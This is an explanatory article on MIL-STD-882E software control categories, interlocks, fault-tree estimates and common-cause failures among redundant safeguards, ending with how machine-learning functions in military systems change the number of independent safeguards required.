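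Categories 2 and 3 both involve independent mechanisms, but they differ most clearly in what happens if nothing intervenes. The category 2 gun fires when its countdown ends, while the category 3 gun does not fire until the officer closes the key. Under the standard, the protection in category 3 must also be adequate to prevent the hazard, whereas in category 2 other systems may only "partially mitigate" it.

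This advantage can disappear when the danger is that a function fails to work. If software must open a vent to stop a tank from bursting, requiring an operator to confirm the command adds another way for the vent to stay closed. Category 3's wording fits functions that must not work at the wrong time much better than functions that must work.

### Interlocks and the missing number

The handbook divides interlocks into two kinds. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, quotes its example of a hardware interlock, a key switch that controls a weapon's safe/arm switch. A software interlock generally needs two or more software signals from independent sources before a function can proceed. The handbook gives four examples:

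- **Checks and flags** confirm that earlier steps have finished before the program continues.
- **Firewalls** separate safety-critical parts of a program from the rest.
- **Come-from programming** makes a routine check that the program reached it from an approved place.
- **Bit combinations** represent a command by a pattern of several bits, so that one flipped bit cannot create it.

These techniques protect against particular errors. A bit combination can stop a memory fault from producing a firing command, but it cannot stop a program that sends the correct combination at the wrong time.

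MIL-STD-882E does not set a number of interlocks for any control category. It refers engineers to the handbook and to AOP-52, NATO's guidance on software in munitions, for help in analyzing software, but not for a required number of interlocks. Smith chose his own numbers for his study. He assumed at least two safety mechanisms when category 2 software controls hardware and when category 3 software issues commands. For category 3 software that supplies information, he read the standard's word "several" as at least three.

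The standard does count interlocks in an appendix, which is guidance and not a requirement. The count applies to a defect that engineers have already found in the software, and it covers the safeguards that would remain if the defect took effect. For a catastrophic or critical accident, the Department of Defense suggests these risk levels:

| Independent interlocks or human actions remaining | Risk level |
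|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

Testers might find that the gun's software can request firing at the wrong time. If the officer's key, the gate switch and the pressure mat are all independent of that software, the risk is low. If the officer relies on a screen driven by the same software, the key is no longer independent, which leaves two interlocks and a medium risk. If the gate switch and the mat also send their signals through that software, no independent interlocks remain and the risk is high, even though the drawing still shows three safeguards.

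Smith's two mechanisms may be compatible with the appendix's three interlocks, because a category 3 command with two hardware mechanisms also needs a control entity, which could be the third safeguard. Without an independent control entity, a design could meet Smith's assumption of two mechanisms and still have medium risk after a software defect.

The appendix gives a human action the same weight as an interlock. This is generous, because the standard's main text ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce risk, below engineered devices and warnings, and advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

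### Smith's fault-tree test

Smith, an engineer at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, wanted to know whether a fault tree with assigned probabilities could confirm that engineers had chosen the right control category. He followed the handbook's rule that software in a fault tree gets a failure probability of 1 unless evidence supports a lower value. With a value of 1, any protection has to come from hardware or people. He gave each hardware failure a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and each operator error 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). These were nominal values, not measurements.

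| Case | Failures that must occur together | Probability of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Software | 1 |
| Category 2, software controls hardware | Software and two safety mechanisms | 10⁻⁸ |
| Category 2, software displays information | Software and the operator | 10⁻³ |
| Category 3, software issues commands | Software and two hardware mechanisms | 10⁻⁸ |
| Category 3, software supplies information | Software and three hardware mechanisms | 10⁻¹² |

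He drew no trees for categories 4 and 5, because he took their definitions to mean that a software failure would not cause an accident. He used the other results to propose a rule of thumb that a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸ suggests category 2, and one between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² suggests category 3.

The trees for software that controls hardware and software that issues commands give the same answer, although the first belongs to category 2 and the second to category 3. The cause is an omission. Smith listed a control entity that wrongly completes the command as one of the failures in category 3, but he left it out of the tree. For the naval gun, his category 3 tree is:

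software × gate switch × pressure mat = 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Adding the officer, with Smith's value for operator error, gives:

1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹¹

The corrected result is well inside his category 3 range. But if the officer always closes the key when the faulty screen shows that the area is clear, the last factor becomes 1 and the result returns to 10⁻⁸. The calculation separates the two categories only if the control entity is independent, so engineers have to establish that independence before they draw the tree.

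The rule of thumb also depends heavily on the nominal values. If each hardware mechanism failed once in 1,000 occasions instead of once in 10,000, the first category 3 tree would give 10⁻⁶, and the rule would place the software in category 2 even though its authority had not changed. This happens because the probability depends on the quality of the system's parts as well as their arrangement, while a control category describes only the arrangement.

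Smith next built a larger tree for an accidental launch from a fictitious launcher. When he set the failure probabilities of the software and firmware to 1, the probability of a launch was 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, so he cautiously assigned category 2. He suggested that the hazard analysis and the program's safety working group could provide further checks. He also tried lower software failure probabilities. At 0.1, with the firmware still at 1, the launch probability fell to 3.77 × 10⁻¹², which he read as category 3.

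A tenfold improvement in the software therefore made an accidental launch about 270,000 times less likely. A drop that large means the tree multiplies several software failures together as if they were independent. If the tree treated them as a single event, as AECL's later Therac-25 analysis did, the same improvement would reduce the launch probability only tenfold, to about 10⁻⁷, and the software would stay in category 2. The result for software that always fails is more trustworthy, because it doesn't depend on software failures being independent.

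Smith excluded software interlocks from all his trees and acknowledged that including them could change his conclusions. If a software interlock runs in the same program as the function it guards, the cautious approach is to give it a failure probability of 1 as well. An interlock on a separate computer might deserve some credit, but the team would need evidence that the two programs don't fail together.

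### Why software gets no failure probability

The Department of Defense defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, but its software index replaces probability with control authority. The department argues that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data, because most software is written for one application. A new gun's firing program, for example, has no history like the records a manufacturer may have of one type of relay in thousands of machines.

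The index does not show how likely an accident is, which a commander would want to know. Two firing functions with the same severity and category get the same index even if one has 200 lines of code and the other has 200,000, although the longer one has far more places for a mistake. Completing the required tasks should make an accident less likely, but the index does not show by how much. The standard states that its criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". Engineers use the results of the tasks in a later risk assessment, which requires judgment.

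The categories describe complexity as well as authority. Category 1 includes complex software with parallel processors and multiple interfaces, while category 2 covers moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. The standard has no rule for classifying a complex, parallel program that a simple independent circuit can stop in time, which fits category 1 by its complexity but category 2 by its limited authority. The choice of category makes no difference for a catastrophic hazard, but for a critical one it determines whether anyone must analyze the code.

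The best argument for the scheme is that engineers might otherwise invent a misleading number, as AECL did when it assigned a computer error an unjustified probability of 10⁻¹¹, which made the software look almost irrelevant to the Therac-25's safety. Reviewers can check a control category by tracing what the software is connected to and asking what else must act, so the category is a reasonable way to decide which software deserves the most scrutiny. It is much weaker evidence that the finished system is safe enough, because software that passes every required task could still contain a fatal mistake.

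### The status of MIL-STD-882F

The military does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F, the successor to MIL-STD-882E. In September 2021 the Pentagon chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the current standard, replace it with civilian standards or combine the two. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard but did not list them. The Air Force would prepare 882F in stages if the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it.

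The military amended the existing standard in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. A June 2026 copy of GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed the amended version, Change 1, as the most current. AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, also listed the 2023 version in August 2026. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page calls for further development of the discipline to deal with autonomy and artificial intelligence, but the Pentagon has not announced new control categories for them.

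## When two safeguards count as two

Safeguards A and B are independent if A's failure does not change the chance that B fails. Multiplying their failure probabilities at an AND-gate relies on this exact meaning, but MIL-STD-882E does not define "independent". Knight and Leveson based a well-known experiment on this definition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

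Suppose safeguard B misses 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). If B also misses 1 in 10,000 of the demands that safeguard A missed, the two count fully as two. If B misses 1 in 10 of them, adding it makes harm only ten times less likely. The pair can also do better than two independent safeguards if B is especially good at catching what A misses.

Whether two safeguards are independent therefore depends on how they fail. Physical separation, separate development teams and diverse design are meant to make failures independent, but each can leave them linked. Two computers at opposite ends of a ship may run the same faulty program. Two teams that never speak to each other may misread the same sentence in a specification, and two different programs may take their readings from the same blocked pipe. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of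 vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe how different people and methods may produce different programs, which may then fail on different occasions. Only the difference in when the programs fail prevents accidents. Proof that two teams worked separately is some evidence of that difference, but does not measure it.

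### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for linked failures is to add one number to the calculation. The beta factor, β, is the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. If each of two channels fails on a fraction p of demands:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) and β is zero, both fail together once in 100 million demands (10⁻⁸). If β is 0.1, meaning a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is less than 10⁻⁸, so both fail together about once in 100,000 demands. That is a thousand times as often as if the channels were independent, and the second channel reduces the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 10,000.

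Even very rare shared failures matter when the channels are reliable. In this example, the two terms are about equal when β is 1 in 10,000. A third channel hardly helps, since the model assumes that the shared cause disables all three.

The best source for β is a record of failures in similar equipment that shows how many disabled more than one channel, but such records are scarce. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 study of hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a system that needs two of its three channels to work and may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if the channels were independent, but only about 5 times with a realistic allowance for common causes. Where records are missing, engineers can use a scoring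 method in IEC 61508 that converts answers about separation, diversity, maintenance and similar matters into β, though the result rests largely on expert judgment.

Littlewood also doubts that β stays the same when engineers improve the channels. Suppose that in the example above, better testing removes nine-tenths of the unshared failures but none of the shared ones. Each channel now fails about 1.9 times in 100,000 demands, roughly a fifth as often as before. The pair still fails about once in 100,000, so β has risen from 0.1 to about 0.53. An engineer who kept using 0.1 would claim an improvement in the pair that had not happened. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether β behaves this way in practice.

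### Ariane 5 flight 501

For design faults, β can be close to 1 when identical channels receive the same inputs. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which measured its motion using the same hardware and software. On the rocket's first flight, on June 4, 1996, both units had to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, broke up and self-destructed.

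The software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, so the number never got this large. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after liftoff. The units shut down on an error because their designers had planned for random hardware failures, in which a healthy spare could have taken over.

Identical copies protect better when they run under different conditions, as two copies of the Therac-25 program might have at Yakima. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many occurred only in particular internal states that the two machines did not share. The Ariane units had no such difference, because they measured the same motion at the same moment.

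### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The usual remedy for identical faults is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few ordinary programs could together be as reliable as one excellent program. Some advocates concluded that each version would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

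Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind these claims. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could consult any textbook but not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every version. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

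The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To test independence, the researchers took each version's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated how often several would fail together by chance:

P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

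If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were in the students' mathematics. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The omission made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37. It made the first version fail on only about one in 4,300 inputs overall, but on all 37 of the inputs where it made the second fail. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so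 distance between the students did not prevent such overlaps.

Voting still reduced failures, from 0.07% of inputs for a single version to about 0.004% for a majority vote, averaged across all possible groups of three. That is a nearly twentyfold improvement, but the voting failure rate was still more than thirty times higher than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Results also varied widely between groups, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

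### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph criticized the study for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in detail in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the criticism was about the quality of the work. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before those 200 tests, which only screened entries for the experiment. They agreed that the procedure was not complete enough for life-critical software, but their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and nobody had shown that a stricter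 process reduces shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not make much difference.

The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found such cases in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. They also argued that the UCLA specification, at 64 pages, prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ.

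A NASA-led group that included Kelly later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a stronger objection about scale. The programs averaged 554 lines, and students wrote them all to solve the same problem. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. But that uncertainty does not justify multiplying failure rates, because multiplying them assumes independence, and the critics had no statistical test that supported it. Diversity can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, multiple versions were more reliable on average than single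 ones.

Writing extra versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made them much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with producing many. The lower cost does not make the versions' errors independent, and the errors of any two trained models can't be assumed to be independent either.

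### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions of a program can fail together even if their developers have no influence on one another. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine every program that developers might write for a given specification. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random and give both the same input:

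1. On a known input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The choice of one program had no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. In use, nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that both fail is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely it varies.

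This gives:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if difficulty is the same on practically every input.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and defeat a version 10% of the time, while the rest never cause a failure. The mean difficulty is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so independence predicts that both versions fail once in a million inputs. In fact both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 on the hard inputs, which are 1% of the total:

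0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Nearly all of this comes from the variance. If the first version has failed, the input must have been hard, so the second version's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The programmers did nothing wrong by working separately, but they were solving the same problem, and the same parts of it were difficult for all of them.

A low failure rate does not show that versions fail independently. Versions that each fail on half of all inputs would be too unreliable to use, but their failures would be independent if every input were equally difficult. Highly reliable versions are strongly dependent if they fail only on the same few difficult inputs.

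Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a case with a more gradual spread of difficulty, in which a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the assumed spread of difficulty, reaching that level would take seventeen versions. Voting also raises the chance of failure on inputs that defeat most versions. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a majority vote among three fails 64.8% of the time.

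Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987, using operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood illustrates it with two emergency cooling pumps. If one does not start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. In an extreme case, every pump of that type would fail in a tenth of conditions and none would fail in the rest. A second pump would then add no protection, because both would fail on the same tenth of demands.

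The theory describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do much better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, even if the teams that wrote them found the same inputs hard. The theory is also difficult to apply in practice, because measuring θ(x) for a new product requires commissioning a large number of versions.

### When covariance is negative

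Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the developers work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). A manager might require one team to use a different programming language or testing method from the other, so that each method, A and B, has its own pattern of difficulty. The formula becomes:

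P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In the example above, suppose each method has its own set of hard inputs, which makes up 1% of all inputs, and has a 10% chance of failing on each input in that set. The chance that both fail then depends on how much the two sets overlap.

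| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | Positive |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | Positive |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Zero |
| None | 0 | Negative |

The third row matches independence because 1% of all inputs are hard for B, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 1 in 100. In the last row, the pair does better than two independent safeguards would.

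Negative covariance would be useful to anyone certifying a system, because multiplying the failure rates would then overstate the risk. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real application at present. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in experimental data from the Knight and Leveson programs, and a negative one in a rather contrived comparison that drew on a separate error-seeding experiment.

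Two different methods of equal average quality should usually produce a better pair than one method used twice, if either version alone can prevent the accident. That advantage can disappear if the second method is worse. If B's programs failed 30% of the time on A's hard inputs, the mixed pair would fail there three times as often as two A programs, however different B's other failures were. Littlewood and colleagues also note that using diverse methods can make some two-out-of-three majority-voting systems less reliable.

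### Looking for shared causes

As with redundant aircraft channels, testing can't settle whether a very reliable pair of safeguards is independent. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. By the same rule, showing that a pair fails no more than once in 100 million demands would require about 460 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to do so. A different argument is possible when one safeguard is simple enough that it might contain no faults, but most pairs don't include such a safeguard.

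Engineers can search for causes that would defeat both safeguards and remove those causes where possible. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers already work this way. They look for common failure modes and change the design to eliminate them or make them less likely, rather than trusting chance to make designs fail differently.

Removing one shared cause of failure can make another more likely. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping programmers apart would have restricted their contact with system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it.

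A reviewer can start with the causes below, tracing each one back from both safeguards until the paths meet or are clearly separate. If the paths meet, the two safeguards should count as one against that cause, unless there is evidence for a specific value of β.

| Shared cause | What to check | How one event could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Supplies, breakers, grounding and cable routes, back to the source | Two controllers on separate circuits lose power when the panel that feeds both burns out |
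| Sensors | Whether both use the same instrument, or the same type in the same conditions | Ice blocks two identical airspeed probes at once |
| Data | Databases, clocks, network messages, configuration files and training examples | Both safeguards read a wrong speed limit from the same map |
| Requirements | Who decided what counts as dangerous, and from which document | Two teams correctly program the same wrong temperature limit |
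| Maintenance | Technicians, tools, procedures, spare parts and software updates | A technician sets both alarms with one faulty gauge |
| Operators | Who answers the alarms, what they can see and what they can switch off | A crew tired of false alarms silences both systems |

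## How an AI function changes the number required

MIL-STD-882E has no separate rules for AI. Engineers give a learned component a severity class, a control category and a list of tasks, as they would a hand-written program. They run into problems when they try to carry out the tasks, and if they can't complete them, the main remaining way to make the system safer is to add safeguards that don't depend on the AI.

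### The Navy's package-delivering robots

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the US Navy office that certifies weapons as safe, paid for a study of how its analysts should handle machine learning. The study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), uses an invented delivery system with parts modeled on real naval research.

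In one scenario, two trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to a recipient, and the robots walk the rest, following GPS waypoints from a planning tool that uses machine learning. Near the destination, a separate function hands navigation to a neural network that looks for the recipient's side profile. The network's developers have only a few real images of recipients and train it mostly on synthetic ones.

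The packages are hazardous, and some people nearby look very similar to the recipient in profile, so the team rated delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic. A timing error can also cause this, because the recipient won't wait for a second package and a late robot might hand its package to somebody else. Checking identity at handover would protect against both errors, while better timing would protect only against the second.

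The team found no gaps in the steps that determine how much a function matters to safety. Severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether or not the function uses AI. If a network can hand over a package and nothing can stop it from doing so, the network is in control category 1 and has a criticality index of 1, as any other program with the same control would be.

At index 1, engineers must analyze the code. One method is to test whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A conventional program might release the package if the robot has arrived and the recipient has entered a passcode, and tests can check both conditions. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few tests can run every line without showing whether the network will recognize the recipient in the rain. Testing every input isn't realistic either, since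 even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has more than 10¹²⁰ possible versions.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the required tasks for such a function would "likely be impossible". They recommend reducing the AI's authority until it fits category 3, where another control entity must complete its command. The index then changes from 1 to 2, and engineers no longer have to analyze the code. They acknowledge that category 3 is harder to reach with AI, because the AI may be the only part of the system that reviews the data and decides what to do.

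Even after the AI moves to category 3, index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's design. The study lists as an open question what that analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. If engineers can't complete the analysis, the program must record a serious risk instead of a high one. Any extra protection comes from the mechanisms that engineers added to qualify for category 3, because the new category doesn't make the network better at recognizing people.

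Under the study's method, engineers must also justify using AI. They give a function one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they used only a sample of the cases it could encounter. If a function has at least one point, its developers must explain why conventional code would not work and whether a person or conventional equipment could check the result. The robots' recognition network would score two points.

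### Adding a person to the robots

*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a companion paper, examines how people could reduce the robots' autonomy. Nagy and Miller argue that a function with human involvement gets a lower criticality rating and no longer needs a code check. For a catastrophic hazard, that is true only if the design reaches category 3. If an operator merely has time to step in before the robot hands over the package, the software is in category 2, where the index is still 1.

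Nagy and Miller give the operator seven controls: steering the robot, changing who receives the package, checking the recipient visually, canceling the delivery, aborting the mission, changing the required likelihood of success, and switching from machine learning to a traditional recognition method. These controls offer very different amounts of protection. A visual check can reveal a mistake if the operator knows what the recipient looks like. An abort button helps only if something prompts the operator to press it. Raising the required likelihood of success is weaker still, because the operator is relying on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

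### Guidance from other services

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is an advisory on software that learns its behavior instead of following pre-programmed rules. It applies to every aircraft the service owns or operates. According to the Air Force, such software typically does not meet all the verification expectations in MIL-HDBK-516C, the military's airworthiness criteria. Programs that use it for safety-critical work may need a special system architecture and tailored criteria, which they should discuss early with the service's specialists. The advisory does not set a minimum number of safeguards.

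One possible architecture is a run-time monitor. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how an aircraft with such a monitor could meet the airworthiness criteria even if nobody can fully verify its neural-network controller. The military has since updated those criteria, publishing MIL-HDBK-516D on May 29, 2026, according to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). The Air Force's advisory applies to all versions of the handbook.

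In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), Britain's Military Aviation Authority advises designers to reduce the criticality of AI elements as far as practicable, for example by using safety monitors developed by traditional methods. The regulator considers it infeasible to test an AI in all foreseeable operating conditions, so designers should plan for the possibility that it may behave abnormally.

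The US Army is less confident than the Navy team that existing methods carry over to AI. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, Mutuel says current safety requirements are likely not adapted to AI. The office has started to update its software safety regulation, and it lists AI among the planned changes for MIL-STD-882F. It expects to review systems whose decisions a person can override, but not yet those that nobody can override.

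### How much testing can show

If engineers can't verify the AI by analyzing it, they could try to show by testing that it rarely errs. Suppose it has the same unknown probability of error, p, on every mission, and that an error on one mission doesn't affect the next. The chance of n missions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, engineers look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

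(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 missions without an error, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the AI errs no more than about once in 100 missions. To support a claim of no more than one error in a million missions, they would need 3 million missions without an error. A fleet of 100 delivery robots, each completing ten missions a day, would take more than eight years to reach that number. If the AI made a single error in that time, the number of missions required would rise to about 4.7 million.

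It is even less feasible to show by testing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods do not make this practical for conventional software. They concluded that reliability growth models, which use the failures that testers find and fix to predict how reliable a program will become, also need far too much testing. Their argument applies equally to a learned component, because this kind of testing checks only whether the outputs are right, not how the software produced them.

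The bound also assumes that the tests match real use. Suppose the robot makes 30,000 test deliveries in dry weather without an error, which gives a bound of one in 10,000. If 5% of real missions take place in rain, and the network errs once in 100 rainy missions, rain alone causes an error once in 2,000 missions:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

The real error rate is then at least five times the bound, even though the statistics are correct. More dry-weather tests would lower the calculated bound and make it more misleading. The problem is worse in war, because an enemy can look for conditions in which the AI fails and then create them. Engineers can't sample those conditions in proportion to how often they will occur, because the enemy decides how often they occur.

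Old test results also don't establish a bound for a retrained network, which may make errors that the old one didn't. The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early users of machine learning in aircraft keep the model fixed after training. A planned update can go wrong too. Nagy and Miller describe a ship's crew that downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download appears to succeed but is corrupt, and the crew can't tell how the weapon will now behave.

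### A worked example

Suppose the Navy's fictional robot must not deliver to the wrong person more than once in a million missions (10⁻⁶). Engineers put the package in a compartment with a lock designed to open only when it reads the recipient's coded tag. The lock opens for somebody else once in 10,000 occasions (10⁻⁴), and an operator makes a mistake once in 1,000 (10⁻³). Smith used the same nominal values in his fault trees.

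The engineers assume that the AI chooses the wrong person on every mission, so its failure probability is 1. The table shows how often the package reaches the wrong person with different safeguards.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Wrong deliveries per mission | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | No |
| One lock | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | No, 100 times too high |
| Two independent locks | 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
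| Two locks that share a tenth of their failures | 1 × about 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁵ | No, 10 times too high |
| One lock and an operator who sees only the AI's output | 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 | 10⁻⁴ | No, 100 times too high |
| One lock and an operator who identifies the recipient independently | 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

Two independent locks do a hundred times better than the target, but two locks that read the same tag are not independent, because both will open if a clerk gives the tag to the wrong person. The fourth row uses a beta factor of 0.1 for such shared causes. Meeting the target would require a beta factor below about 0.01, lower than any value in the hardware data that Littlewood cited. The engineers would do better to give the second lock a different key, such as a code that another office sends directly to the recipient.

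The operator in the fifth row sees only a message that the AI has confirmed the recipient's identity, and relies on it as the naval officer relies on the firing computer's screen. Even a careful operator will approve the delivery when the message is wrong, so the last factor is 1 instead of 10⁻³.

An operator who compares a live camera image with a photograph of the recipient could provide substantial protection, but how much is uncertain. The US Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), in the version for a test center in Tennessee, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. With one lock, the robot meets the target only if the operator misses at most one wrong recipient in 100. If the operator missed one in 10, the upper end of the Air Force's range, wrong deliveries would be ten times as frequent as the target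 allows.

The test center also limits how much credit analysts can give to human action, whether or not AI is involved. An analyst who relies on human action as a major way to reduce risk can't rate the accident as less likely than "occasional", which the center defines as one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. An analyst there could not, for example, rely on the operator to support a claim of one wrong delivery in 10 million missions.

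The AI increases the number of locks needed because the engineers can't claim credit for its reliability. Suppose a conventional device with a long service record chose the recipient instead, and erred once in 1,000 missions. One independent lock would be enough, with a 10⁻⁷ probability that both the device and the lock fail on a mission. With the AI, the engineers need two independent locks.

### Four roles for the AI

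The effect on the count also depends on what the AI does in the system.

| Role | Example | Effect of an AI error on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Orders the compartment to open | Creates the danger, but safeguards that don't depend on the AI still count |
| Interlock | Keeps the compartment shut unless it recognizes the recipient | The AI's own check does not count |
| Sole source of information | Tells the locks and the operator who the recipient is | Every safeguard that relies on this information drops out |
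| Adviser | Suggests where to find the recipient, whom the operator then identifies separately | No safeguard drops out |

Safeguards that get all their information from the same AI do not count as protection against that AI's errors. Suppose both locks open when the recognition network sends a "match" signal, and the operator sees the same signal on a screen. If the network mistook a stranger for the recipient, neither the locks nor the operator would stop the delivery, so the number of safeguards against that error is zero. All three might still help with other failures, such as a short circuit that could open one lock.

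Under this approach, an AI interlock does not count as an independent safeguard, so adding one does not change the count. Replacing a conventional interlock with an AI one lowers the count by one. This reduction can be easy to miss if the new interlock performs better in everyday use, for example by stopping fewer correct deliveries.

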